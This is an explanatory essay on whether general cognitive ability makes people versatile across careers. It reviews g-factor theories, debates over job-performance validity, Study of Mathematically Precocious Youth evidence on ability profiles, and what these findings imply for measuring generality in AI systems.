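# General cognitive ability and versatility across careers: evidence from people and what it implies for AI

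## What the question asks and the terms it needs

General cognitive ability is what performance on many different mental tests has in common. Psychologists estimate it with an IQ score or a similar composite, and for more than a century they have studied how far it accounts for success at school and at work. Versatility across careers is a separate concept. It means that a person who does well in one line of work would also do well in others. The puzzle is that general ability appears to help in almost every job, yet able people mostly stay in one line of work.

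Gottfredson, a sociologist who studies the mental demands of jobs, compares higher general ability in *g Theory* to a tailwind that helps in nearly every area of life, strongly in some and weakly in others. She finds the advantage largest in tasks that have a correct outcome, involve complex information and are done by one person working alone. On versatility across careers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multiple jobholders by selected demographic and economic characteristics* reports that about 9.0 million Americans, 5.5% of people in work, held more than one job in November 2026, down from 5.8% a year earlier. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because official statistics tend to understate informal and platform work such as ride-hailing (Neelakantan, 2026, *How Prevalent Is Holding Multiple Jobs in the Postpandemic Labor Market?*). But the rate counts jobs rather than careers,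 so it includes people such as a nurse who works shifts at two hospitals.

One view is that general ability improves performance in most jobs, so an able person could have done well in many of them. A competing view is that people excel where their particular pattern of strengths fits the work. Economists add that even a person who could do several jobs well gains by specialising in one.

### The positive manifold and the g factor

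In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. The table gives an example from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, analysed the scores of 1,112 people representative of Hungary's population. In the vocabulary test people define words, in block design they copy a pattern with coloured blocks, and in coding they match symbols to digits against the clock. A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no tendency to rise together, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.

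| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Block design | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | | | |
| Arithmetic | .52 | 1 | | |
| Block design | .49 | .58 | 1 | |
| Coding | .46 | .42 | .49 | 1 |

These four tests seem to have little in common, but the lowest correlation among them is .42. The full Hungarian test has fifteen parts, and all 105 correlations between those parts are positive, ranging from .30 to .75.

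The g factor is the single statistical factor that best summarises such correlations. One common way to extract it is to find the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variance as possible, where variance is a measure of how spread out people's scores are. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, this sum accounts for a share of (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The four tests above correlate at .49 on average, which gives about 62%. For all fifteen Hungarian subtests, the share is about 54%. In a long battery, the share is close to the average correlation, so "the g factor explains half the variance" means nearly the same as "the tests correlate at about .5".

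Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, say the first factor typically explains 40–60% of the variance. The pattern also appears outside rich Western countries. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019) pooled 97 samples with more than 52,000 people, and the first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average, though this varied a good deal between samples (standard deviation 12.9 points). *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that all 55 correlations among eleven tests were positive in a sample of 217 Ecuadorian adults. The choice of tests also seems to matter little. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites work in which g factors from independently built batteries correlated above .95.

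All of this concerns differences between people. Someone with a high g score does better than others on most tests, but is not necessarily equally good at everything. The g factor also cannot explain abilities that everyone shares. Nearly all humans can learn to farm or keep accounts, and a capacity that everyone had equally would produce no correlations between test scores. *Beyond Structure and Change* makes a similar distinction in the study of development, where the g factor describes well how children differ in the abilities they have reached but does not by itself organise change within each child.

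### Why one factor need not mean one cause

The most common reading of the g factor is that people differ in one thing, perhaps mental speed or working memory, that raises or lowers every test score. That reading may be right, but the correlations between scores do not establish it. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates why with two examples. Several mediocre thermometers agree because the same temperature drives all their readings, whereas an economic index summarises many measurements without causing any of them.

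Two rival explanations treat the g factor as more like the index. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that every test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, which he never specified. Any two tests will share some of these processes, so their scores will correlate even if the processes are unrelated. Conway and colleagues defend a modern version, process overlap theory, in which the widely shared processes are mainly those that control attention, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. No single process enters into every test. The theory also matters for careers because it holds that strength in one domain cannot make up for weakness in another, so a person who fails the spatial part of a problem fails the whole problem, however good their verbal reasoning.

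The other rival, mutualism, attributes the positive correlations between abilities to how those abilities develop. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what a new word means. In van der Maas and colleagues' mathematical model, each ability grows towards its own ceiling and gets small boosts from the others. The ceilings are uncorrelated, so there is no single source of differences between people, yet the adult abilities are still positively correlated.

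Researchers have not settled on any of these accounts. After a century, they still do not agree on what the cause in the single-cause view is. Critics of the sampling view object that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, which is hard to explain if all abilities draw on a common pool. One critic of mutualism has argued that the g factor is already stable at age three, before the abilities have had much time to strengthen each other; van der Maas and a colleague dispute the premise. Direct evidence that abilities strengthen each other is mixed. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports that the two abilities support each other's growth. But *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, a comment on a 2026 study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren,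 disputes a similar conclusion. Schmank and colleagues found that a network model with no g factor fitted the Hungarian scores better than the traditional hierarchy did, though they warn against comparing the two directly, because they used the data to shape the network but fixed the hierarchy in advance. Van der Maas and colleagues think all three mechanisms may play a part.

The dispute hardly matters for predicting how someone will do on the next test, but it matters more for predicting how they would do in a career unlike any they have tried. If a single cause produces the g factor, an able person should have an advantage in any mentally demanding job. If overlapping processes produce it, the person has an advantage only to the extent that the new job uses the same processes, and weakness in one domain may be enough to remove it.

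### Level and profile

A person's level is their overall standing in general cognitive ability. Their ability profile is their pattern of strengths and weaknesses across specific abilities, such as verbal, mathematical or spatial ability. Two people with the same IQ can have very different profiles.

This can easily happen with correlations of the size in the table. If the correlation is .52, people whose vocabulary is two standard deviations above average (roughly the top 2%) will on average be only about one standard deviation above the mean in arithmetic. If scores follow a bell curve, about one in nine of these people will be below average at arithmetic.

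Abilities can be highly correlated without being interchangeable. Humphreys and Lubinski (1996) note that verbal scores correlate at about .70 to .80 with "performance" scores, which come from non-verbal tasks such as puzzles and blocks. Yet neither alone is an adequate measure of general intelligence, and the two relate differently to outcomes in education and work. Gottfredson puts more weight on the overall level of ability. She argues that specific abilities predict outcomes mostly because they also reflect general ability, and that they appear to distinguish only between occupations with the same level of mental demand. On this view, a spatial strength may help decide between architecture and law, but hardly between architecture and clerical work.

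### Four meanings of "good at many careers"

People use the phrase for at least four different things:

- **Potential.** The person could have become good at any one of many careers, given the training. Writers on gifted education call a strong form of this multipotentiality: uniformly high abilities, and in some definitions equally strong interests, so that many careers fit equally well.
- **Present skill.** The person is good at several careers at once, and could start work in any of them tomorrow.
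- **Mobility.** The person can move from one career to another quickly and reach a good standard in the new one.
- **Practice.** The person actually works in several careers, together or in turn.

Marta, an invented example, scored in the top 1% on verbal, mathematical and spatial tests at eighteen, and could have trained successfully as a lawyer, an engineer or a doctor. She became an anaesthetist. At forty-five she is excellent at it, has never had a second career and does not want one. She could not draft a commercial contract or calculate the load on a steel beam. She could probably move into medical device design within a year or two, because much of what she knows would apply there. Law would take her about as long to learn as it takes any other bright beginner.

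Marta has the potential for many careers but currently has the skills for only one. Her mobility depends on which career she wants to move into. In practice she is a complete specialist. Her neighbour Tomas, also invented, runs a small farm, drives the school bus and keeps the books for two shops. He practises three occupations competently, which doesn't require an unusual IQ.

Counting the jobs someone has held is a poor way to judge their potential, as is using a high test score to judge their present skill. The number of jobs people hold also depends on their motives and circumstances. Marta stays in medicine partly because it pays well and she likes it, while Tomas may do three jobs because none of them pays enough.

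### The careers that people did not follow

The main obstacle to research on versatility is that employers and researchers normally observe each person in only one career, so they have to infer how well that person would perform in all the others.

Even if general ability predicts performance in each of two jobs, people who are good at one may not be good at the other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that across the whole population general ability would correlate at .5 with performance in law and at .5 with performance in surgery. The correlation between a person's performance in law and in surgery could then be anywhere from −.5 to 1. If general ability is the only thing that connects the two, the correlation is .5 × .5, or .25, which is weak. It would be higher if diligence, say, also helps in both jobs, and lower if some trait that helps in court does harm in the operating theatre.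 Measuring the correlation directly would require people who have done both jobs, and there are very few of them.

Selection makes it even harder to compare how well the same person would do in different careers. People choose work they expect to be good at, and employers and professional schools turn away those who seem unsuited. The surgeons a researcher can observe are therefore likely to be better at surgery than equally intelligent lawyers would have been with the same training. Career changers provide some evidence of how the same person does in different fields, but they are also a selected group. Some leave because they were doing badly, others because they had unusual reason to expect success elsewhere. Test scores avoid the problem of missing outcomes because everyone can take the same tests, but they don't measure performance in a career.

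### Why the question arises for AI

Some people reason that if more intelligent humans tend to be better at most things, then more intelligent AI systems should be too. According to Krakauer, Hendrycks and colleagues made versatility part of the definition of artificial general intelligence, proposing in 2025 that an AI system should qualify once it is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Bubeck and colleagues had earlier taken the ability of OpenAI's GPT-4 to solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law as a sign of general intelligence. The researcher François Chollet objected to this kind of inference, arguing that enough training data can produce skill at a task without any general capacity to reason.

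Krakauer observes that AI researchers have largely conducted this debate without drawing on the literature on human intelligence. The dispute over why people's test scores correlate applies fairly directly to AI. AI systems that do well on one test might also do well on others because they share a mechanism for drawing inferences, because they trained on overlapping data, or because later systems are better than earlier ones at everything. Researchers need to measure whether a general capability factor, the AI counterpart of the g factor, appears in these scores. This is easier in one respect than it is with people, because a researcher can give the same AI system legal, medical and engineering problems on the same afternoon and need not guess how it would have done in professions it did not enter.

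## The case that general ability improves performance in most jobs

Psychologists have given mental tests to job applicants and employees since the early 1900s and compared the scores with how well those people did their jobs. They call the correlation between scores and performance the test's validity. Most of the evidence that an able person could succeed in many careers comes from this research on hiring.

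The best-known summary is Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), which covers 85 years of findings on 19 ways of choosing employees. It attributes the effect of ability mainly to learning. Every job requires its own knowledge, and people with higher general ability learn it faster and end up with more of it, which makes them better at the work. Ability also improves performance directly, but Schmidt and Hunter estimate that this effect is only about 20% as large as the effect through knowledge, or about 50% as large in supervisory jobs.

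If general ability improves performance by helping people learn their jobs, a single score for it should predict performance in nearly every occupation. Nurses, electricians and tax inspectors learn different things, but they all have a lot to learn. The advantage is largest in complex work. Gottfredson's explanation, in *Why g matters* (1997), is that general ability is essentially the ability to deal with complexity.

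Until the late 1970s most psychologists in the field believed that subtle differences between jobs decided how much a test could predict, because studies of the same test in the same kind of job kept giving different validities. Schmidt and Hunter argued that most of the disagreement was chance, because a typical study had only 40 to 70 employees. If the true correlation were .25 in every workplace, studies of 50 people would mostly give results between about 0 and .5. In meta-analyses, which combine many studies and allow for this kind of error, the real differences between workplaces looked small, although differences in the complexity of the work remained important.

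### Complex jobs and experienced workers

Hunter's analysis for the US Department of Labor covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The validity of general ability for predicting job performance was .58 in professional and managerial jobs, .56 in complex technical jobs, .51 in jobs of medium complexity, .40 in semi-skilled jobs and .23 in unskilled jobs. Schmidt and Hunter's much-quoted .51 is the figure for medium-complexity jobs, which made up 62% of American jobs, and not an average for all jobs.

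Workers in complex jobs also differ more in how much they produce. According to Schmidt and Hunter, the standard deviation of output is about 19% of the average in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs and 48% in managerial and professional ones. Someone two standard deviations above average in ability should therefore produce about 56% more than the average worker in a professional or managerial job (2 × .58 × 48%), but about 9% more in an unskilled job (2 × .23 × 19%). Later researchers dispute validities as high as these (.58 and .23), but halving both would still leave the advantage about six times as large in professional work as in unskilled work.

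There is little sign that the advantage fades as slower learners gain experience. Schmidt and Hunter report that in mid-level jobs, performance rises steadily over roughly the first five years and then levels off, while ability continues to predict performance indefinitely. Similarly, among about 10,000 people in 31 US military occupations, test scores predicted job-specific performance about equally well whatever the length of service. However, Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, found that validities were about .11 lower in studies that measured performance some time after the test, so an old score may predict less well than a recent one.

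Experience still matters a great deal in the first years of a job. Among workers with up to five years in the job, length of experience correlated at .33 with supervisors' ratings and at .47 with scores on a hands-on test of the work. An able person who enters a new career may well perform worse for some years than less able colleagues who started earlier.

### Whether a tailored mix of abilities predicts better

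In *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004), Schmidt and Hunter present evidence that weighting specific abilities differently for each job predicts performance no better than general ability alone. Such a weighting might count spatial ability more for machinists and verbal ability more for editors.

The positive manifold makes this less surprising. Suppose four tests all correlate with one another at .49, the average for the four Hungarian subtests described earlier. One employer gives vocabulary three times the weight of each other test, and another does the same for coding. Their total scores will correlate at about .91, so the employers will rank most applicants similarly.

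Nye and colleagues think earlier research didn't test specific abilities fairly. Most of the older studies used verbal and mathematical tests, which overlap so much with general ability that they could add little to its prediction of performance. When Nye and colleagues included abilities such as visual processing and processing speed, specific abilities explained a further 16 percentage points of the variance in how well people did their core tasks. That is a large gain, given that a validity of .31 explains only about 10% of the variance.

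This result is uncertain, partly because Nye and colleagues took the correlations from different sets of studies, so nobody observed the 16-point gain in a single group of workers. In their data, tests of general ability predicted supervisors' ratings less well (.23) than tests of quantitative knowledge (.33), which may partly reflect differences between the studies that used each kind of test.

They also found that specific abilities did not predict performance any better when they matched the job's tasks. If that holds up, a strength in processing speed is useful in many jobs, as general ability is. This would be evidence against the claim that one overall score is enough to predict performance, but it would not show that people's strengths confine them to particular kinds of work. Separate evidence addresses whether patterns of ability predict which careers people enter and excel in.

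### How researchers correct a validity

Estimates of validity start from fairly low raw correlations, and researchers disagree about how far to correct them upwards. They make two corrections.

The first correction allows for error in the measure of performance. Most studies rely on supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree. The second correction allows for range restriction. Employers turn some applicants away, so the employees in a study usually differ less in ability than the applicants did. Effort, luck and everything else then account for a larger share of the variation in their performance, and the correlation with ability falls.

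Here is an example with invented but realistic numbers:

1. Among a firm's employees, test scores correlate at .24 with supervisors' ratings.
2. The ratings have a reliability of .60, which means that two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at .60. Dividing .24 by the square root of .60 gives .31.
3. Applicants' test scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, but the scores of those hired have a standard deviation of only 10. The ratio *U* is 15/10, or 1.5.
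4. The standard formula for the corrected correlation is *rU*/√(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)). With *r* = .31 and *U* = 1.5, it gives .44.

The two corrections nearly double the raw figure. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, recommend correcting for reliability first, because the reliability estimate normally comes from the same narrowed group of employees. The formula in step 4 assumes the firm hired people on the test alone, which is very rare. Other formulas cover the usual case, where the firm hired partly or wholly on something else.

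Even the first correction depends on the choice of reliability estimate. Sackett and colleagues used .60 for ratings of overall performance, but they cite newer estimates of .61 for non-managerial jobs and .46 for managerial ones. With a reliability of .46, step 2 would give .35 instead of .31.

### From .51 to .31 to .22

Sackett and colleagues accept the formulas, but they first argued in 2022 that earlier researchers had corrected for range restriction in studies that probably had little of it. About 80% of validity studies are concurrent, meaning that researchers test people who already work for the employer. The rest are predictive studies, in which researchers usually test applicants and measure their performance later. Only predictive studies normally show how much the applicants varied, and restriction in them can be severe because the employer may have used the test to hire. Meta-analysts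 commonly took the average restriction from the studies that reported it and applied it to all the others.

In a concurrent study, the employer has usually chosen people by something other than the ability test, which narrows the range of ability less than one might expect. If a firm hires the top 10% of applicants on an overall impression that correlates at .5 with general ability, the standard deviation of ability among those hired will still be about 89% of that among all applicants. Correcting for this narrowing would raise an observed validity of .31 only to .34.

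Sackett and colleagues therefore made no range correction for general ability and estimated its average validity at .31. Validity varied considerably between settings, with a standard deviation of .14, so about 80% of true validities should lie between .13 and .49. Ability also no longer ranked near the top of the list of predictors. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, ranked first at .42, followed by job knowledge tests at .40.

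The range correction explains only part of the fall from .51 to .31, apparently about two-thirds. Hunter had estimated that the standard deviation of ability among the employees in his data was .67 times that of the national workforce, and correcting .31 with that ratio raises it to .44. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that the older figure describes jobs of medium complexity, while the newer one mixes jobs of every level.

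Most of the data behind both figures are more than fifty years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The raw validity was .16, or .22 after correction for unreliable performance measures and, in predictive studies only, for range restriction.

Sackett and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of this analysis, suggest two reasons for the decline. There are fewer manufacturing jobs, in which performance mostly meant the quantity and quality of output, and more jobs involve teamwork, so supervisors now also judge people on how well they cooperate. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, find the decline paradoxical because work has become more complex, and validity is supposed to rise with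 complexity. Both could be right if ability now matters more for doing the tasks but the tasks count for less in supervisors' ratings.

### Objections to the lower estimates

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, identified conditions under which concurrent studies can also have substantial range restriction. Sackett and colleagues agree that such conditions exist, but calculate that the hiring method must correlate above about .70 with the test and the employer must hire no more than about one applicant in ten. They consider it implausible that the average study met both conditions. In a separate reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), they favour correction whenever researchers have the information to do it properly, but say that researchers usually lack this information in a meta-analysis.

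Other critics answer that the information exists. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* points out that many reports of concurrent studies include the standard deviations needed for a correction. Hunter used such figures to compare the employees in each study with the national workforce. Cucina and Hayes also cite a large meta-analysis of clerical jobs in which raw validities were almost the same in predictive studies (.23) and concurrent ones (.21). If restriction were much more severe in predictive studies, their raw validities should have been lower. This evidence is suggestive, though applicants and employees differ in how hard they try on a test, which could hide the effect of a difference in restriction.

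Sackett and colleagues object to Hunter's use of the workforce as the reference group, because the people who apply for a particular job may already be more alike than workers in general. Later research found that applicants do vary less than the workforce, but only by about 10%. The table shows how different assumptions about range restriction would change a validity of .31.

| Standard deviation of ability among employees, as a share of the comparison group's | Corrected validity |
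|---|---|
| 1.00 (no restriction) | .31 |
| .89 (hiring on an impression, as in the example above) | .34 |
| .74 (Hunter's ratio, if applicants vary 10% less than the workforce) | .40 |
| .67 (Hunter's ratio, compared with the whole workforce) | .44 |

The critics disagree about where the restriction comes from. Kulikowski thinks that people sort themselves into jobs that suit their ability, and that employers select for ability without a test whenever they consider education or interview applicants. Cucina and Hayes doubt that people sort themselves this way, because most people are poor judges of their own ability. They add that only 4% of the studies in Hunter's data concerned jobs that required a degree. Schoen, in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, rejects the terms of the debate and argues that using corrected validities for hiring is dubious.

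Employers need to compare the people who apply for a particular job, so Sackett and colleagues' caution seems reasonable for them. But versatility concerns how people would do in jobs they never applied for, which makes the whole workforce the better comparison. Cucina and Hayes note that Hunter's data came from a career guidance test, which state employment offices gave to unemployed people who might have gone into almost any line of work, and that his correction may be defensible for that purpose. For versatility, then, .31 is probably too low. Applying Hunter's ratio to the 21st-century figure of .22 gives about .32, and applying it to .31 gives .44. The true figure for supervisors' ratings probably lies in that range, if Hunter's ratio is roughly right for modern jobs, which nobody has shown.

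### What counts as good performance

Much of the disagreement may be about supervisors' ratings. Using data that Hunter had collected separately, Cucina and Hayes calculated an average validity of .27 when supervisors rated workers and .49 when workers performed job tasks under observation. Neither figure includes a range correction. Nye and colleagues found a smaller difference, with validities of .23 for subjective measures of task performance and .37 for objective ones such as sales.

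The US Army's Project A, a large study of soldiers in the 1980s, found a far larger gap. After correction for range restriction, general ability correlated at .65 with general soldiering proficiency but at only .15 with a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers. The .65 probably overstates how well ability tests predict proficiency, because the proficiency measure included written tests of job knowledge as well as hands-on tasks and ratings, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on another.

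Sackett and colleagues argue that hands-on tests are not simply better than ratings, because the two measure different things. A soldier repairing a radio while an examiner watches will normally make a full effort, so the test shows the best he can do. Ratings reflect what people do over months, when motivation matters more. Cucina and Hayes reply that personality scores predicted the hands-on measures at least as well as they predicted the ratings, which would be odd if the tests captured only ability at full effort.

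The lower estimates have also changed the advice that some psychologists give employers. Berry, Lievens and colleagues conclude in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* that dropping ability tests from a set of six common hiring methods generally reduces validity little or not at all. This does not mean that ability has little effect on performance, because some of the other methods partly measure ability too. By Schmidt and Hunter's figures, structured interviews correlate with ability at .30 and questionnaires about people's past experience at .50. Job knowledge tests, which Berry and colleagues did not include, also correlate with ability at about .50 in Cucina and Hayes's calculations. We would expect this correlation if ability improves performance mainly by helping people learn.

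The evidence for general ability may be strongest for learning. Schmidt and Hunter put its validity for success in job training at .56, with no clear difference between simple and complex jobs. They used the same disputed range correction, and Sackett and colleagues note that nobody had yet re-examined the estimate. But Cucina and Hayes cite a study of more than 26,000 trainees at ten US Navy schools that used a different correction and found .55. For Marta, the anaesthetist in the earlier example, these figures are better evidence of how well she would get through law school than of how good a lawyer she would be ten years later.

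### From one job to several

A validity describes performance in one job, but it can also be used to estimate versatility. If someone is two standard deviations above average in general ability (roughly the top 2%), their expected performance in any given job is twice the validity, in standard deviations above average. The table shows this for each of the three estimates, along with some further consequences. It assumes that scores and performance follow bell curves, that all the jobs have the same validity, and that only general ability links performance in one job with performance in another.

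| | Validity .51 | Validity .31 | Validity .22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance, in standard deviations above average | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Chance of being above average in one given job | 88% | 74% | 67% |
| Chance of being above average in all of three given jobs | 69% | 41% | 31% |
| Chance of being in the top 2% in one given job | 13% | 7% | 5% |
| Correlation between performance in two jobs, across everyone | .26 | .10 | .05 |

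A person of average ability has a 50% chance of being above average in one job and a 12.5% chance of being above average in all three. Even on the lowest estimate, therefore, high ability greatly improves the odds of being good at several jobs. But on any of the three estimates, most people with very high ability will not be among the best in a randomly chosen job.

The last row of the table instead describes someone who is known to be good at one job but whose general ability nobody has tested. It is the square of the validity, as in the earlier example of law and surgery. If the validity is .31, a surgeon two standard deviations above average at surgery should be only about 0.2 standard deviations above average at law. The figure is this low because most of what makes her exceptional is something other than general ability, and the calculation assumes that none of it carries over to law.

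Other shared traits also raise the correlation between performance in two jobs. The best-studied is conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful, organised and hard-working. It is roughly uncorrelated with general ability, so its contribution can be added to that of general ability. Sackett and colleagues put its validity at .21, which adds .21², or about .04, and raises the middle estimate from .10 to .14. With Schmidt and Hunter's older figures of .51 for general ability and .31 for conscientiousness, the correlation is about .36.

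The correlation between performance in two jobs is also higher across the whole workforce than among applicants. Applying Hunter's ratio to Sackett and colleagues' estimate gives a validity of .44. At that validity, the correlation would be about .19 through general ability alone, and about .24 with conscientiousness added. Within a selective profession, the correlation would be lower. Surgeons differ less in general ability than the population does, so ranking them by skill would be even less useful for predicting which of them would have made good lawyers.

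The correlation between performance in two jobs also depends on the kind of jobs, because it is the product of their validities. By Hunter's figures for different levels of job complexity, performance in two professional jobs would correlate at about .34, performance in a professional and an unskilled job at .13, and performance in two unskilled jobs at .05. General ability therefore gives people the most versatility among demanding careers, which also take the longest to learn.

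The choice between supervisors' ratings and hands-on tests makes a similar difference. General ability has a validity of .49 for hands-on tests, which implies a correlation of .24 between performance in two jobs. Its validity of .27 for supervisors' ratings implies a correlation of .07. Able people therefore look considerably more versatile when job performance is defined as being able to do the tasks rather than being rated highly by a supervisor.

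## The case that people's pattern of abilities decides where they excel

General ability improves a person's odds in nearly every job, but it doesn't explain why one able person becomes a physicist and another a novelist. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow attribute much of this difference to people's pattern of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability. They argue that this pattern predicts the field in which people achieve, while their level of ability predicts how much they achieve. They also reject multipotentiality, the idea that gifted people are equally good at everything. They think gifted people only seem that way because most tests are too easy to reveal their relative strengths.

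### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

Most of the evidence for this view comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the early 1970s and Lubinski and Benbow later took over. By 2016, its researchers had followed about 5,000 people for up to 45 years (Nature, 2016).

The children in SMPY took the SAT, a university entrance exam that Americans usually take at 17 or 18, by the age of 13. At that age, a score of 500 out of 800 in mathematics or 430 in the verbal part marked the top 1 in 200, and 700 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal part marked the top 1 in 10,000. At 18, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum on both parts, which would have hidden their relative strengths. The researchers preferred the SAT to an IQ score because, as Vanderbilt University (2014) explains, an IQ score alone does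 not reveal a person's pattern of abilities.

Marta, the invented anaesthetist, scored in the top 1% on every test at eighteen. If she had taken the SAT at twelve, she might have scored 710 on the mathematics section and 450 on the verbal section. Both scores are exceptional for a twelve-year-old, but the mathematics score is about fifty times rarer.

Differences in level of ability matter even among people in the top 1%. Lubinski and Kell's *Three Crucial Dimensions for Students with Intellectual Gifts* describes 2,329 SMPY participants whom researchers divided into quarters by total SAT score. More than 25 years later, the researchers compared how many in each quarter had earned a doctorate, published scientific or literary work, obtained a patent or reached the top 5% of incomes. The odds of each were between 2.3 and 5.0 times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom quarter.

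Researchers study profile separately from level by calculating tilt, which is a person's mathematical score minus their verbal score. Someone who scores 650 in mathematics and 450 in verbal has the same total as someone who scores 500 and 600, but tilts in the opposite direction. If scores on the two parts of the test vary equally, tilt is uncorrelated with the total, which measures overall level. Among more than 2,400 SMPY participants, those who took degrees or academic posts in the humanities tended to have a verbal tilt, while those who did so in science and engineering tended to have a mathematical one.

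### From age 13 to age 48

The best-known SMPY result adds spatial ability, the skill of picturing and manipulating shapes in the mind. In the late 1970s, 563 thirteen-year-olds with SAT scores in the top 0.5% also took spatial tests designed for high school seniors. *Creativity and Technical Innovation* (Kell, Lubinski, Benbow and Steiger, 2013) reports what the group had achieved by age 48.

By then, 160 of the 563 had published peer-reviewed work or obtained a patent. The researchers put each of them in one of four groups:

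- 27 had published in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences.
- 35 had published in biology or medicine.
- 65 had published in other sciences, technology, engineering or mathematics.
- 33 had a patent but no publication.

The researchers then looked for the combinations of test scores that best separated the four groups. Mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variance between the groups, and spatial scores explained another 7.5%. (The abstract of the original paper gives 10.8% and 7.6%.) People who had published in the humanities or social sciences had been stronger in verbal than spatial ability at 13, and people with patents had been stronger in spatial ability. Those who had published in science and engineering tended to have been high in all three abilities.

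If there were two equally common fields instead of four groups, explaining 18% of the variance would mean that someone who knew only the test scores could guess a person's field correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who knew only the mathematical and verbal scores would be right about 63% of the time.

The 18% estimate could be too high or too low. With only 160 people in four groups, three scores unrelated to their fields would still seem to explain about 6% of the variance by chance, so 18% is probably somewhat too high. But everyone in the sample had extremely high SAT scores, and this range restriction probably makes profiles look less important than they would in a wider population. The analysis also concerns only the type of achievement, because it excludes the other 403 participants, who had no publication or patent of these kinds.

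### Two samples from the top 1 in 10,000

*Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed 320 SMPY participants of even greater ability, who had scored at least 700 on the mathematics part or 630 on the verbal part before they turned 13. When the participants were about 38, the researchers searched the internet for their jobs, awards, patents and publications. In an earlier survey, 44% had reported holding a doctorate, compared with about 2% of the general population and 23% of people in the top 1% of ability.

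Their fields still matched their patterns of ability. Those who worked or published in the humanities had been relatively stronger in verbal ability, and those in science and engineering had been relatively stronger in mathematical ability. Lawyers fell in between. The differences between these groups would probably have been larger on a harder test, because the future physicists and astronomers averaged 740 in mathematics, close to the maximum of 800.

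Makel and colleagues repeated the comparison in *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (2016) with 259 people whom Duke University's Talent Identification Program had selected by the same standard. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents. One had argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court, and another was a professional poker player. Profile and field matched in this sample too, and the researchers concluded that even profoundly gifted people "primarily do what they are best at".

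Both programmes selected children in a way that made uneven profiles more common in these samples. A child with 700 in mathematics and 450 in the verbal part qualified, but a child with 690 and 620 did not, despite a much higher total. The samples are therefore good evidence that profile predicts field when the profile is uneven, but poor evidence of how common uneven profiles are among able people.

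High scores might also have led children to choose a field. A reviewer of one SMPY paper suggested that teachers had learned of the mathematical scores and given high scorers special opportunities, which later helped them get into better universities. In response, the researchers separately analyzed the 240 participants who attended a top-15 graduate school and the 766 who attended others. In both groups, the mathematical score at 13 still predicted who would obtain patents and publish in science and engineering. Attending a better graduate school therefore doesn't explain the result, although early encouragement still might.

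### General and specific abilities in a national sample

SMPY can't show whether profiles matter for people of ordinary ability. In *General Mental Ability and Specific Abilities*, Lang and Kell used data from Project TALENT, which tested about 5% of American high school students in 1960. They used twelve of the tests to calculate scores for verbal, mathematical and spatial ability, and the same twelve to calculate a score for general ability. They then compared how well the four scores predicted pay and job prestige about eleven years later, and household income fifty years later.

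Psychologists usually make this comparison with incremental analysis. They first calculate how much variance general ability explains, then add the specific abilities and see how much the total rises. This method attributes any variance that general and specific abilities both explain to general ability. The overlap is very large. In Lang and Kell's data, each specific score correlated with general ability at between .85 and .91 after correction for measurement error.

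Lang and Kell argue that general ability should get credit for all the variance it explains jointly with specific abilities only if it causes those abilities. Under the sampling and mutualism accounts of the g factor, it does not, so Lang and Kell also used relative-importance analysis, which does not assume that either causes the other. This method calculates how much each score improves the prediction when used alone, when added to one other score, when added to two others, and so on. The average of these gains is that score's share of the explained variance.

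| Share of variance explained | Pay, 1971–74 | Job prestige, 1971–74 | Household income, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability alone | 5.0% | 20.8% | 10.5% |
| All four scores together | 12.6% | 22.9% | 12.3% |
| **Relative-importance shares** | | | |
| General ability | 2.3% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| Verbal ability | 3.0% | 6.2% | 2.2% |
| Mathematical ability | 2.3% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Spatial ability | 5.0% | 3.2% | 2.1% |

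Adding specific abilities to general ability improved the prediction of prestige and later income by only about two percentage points. But in the relative-importance analysis, mathematical ability contributed at least as much as general ability to predicting each of the three outcomes.

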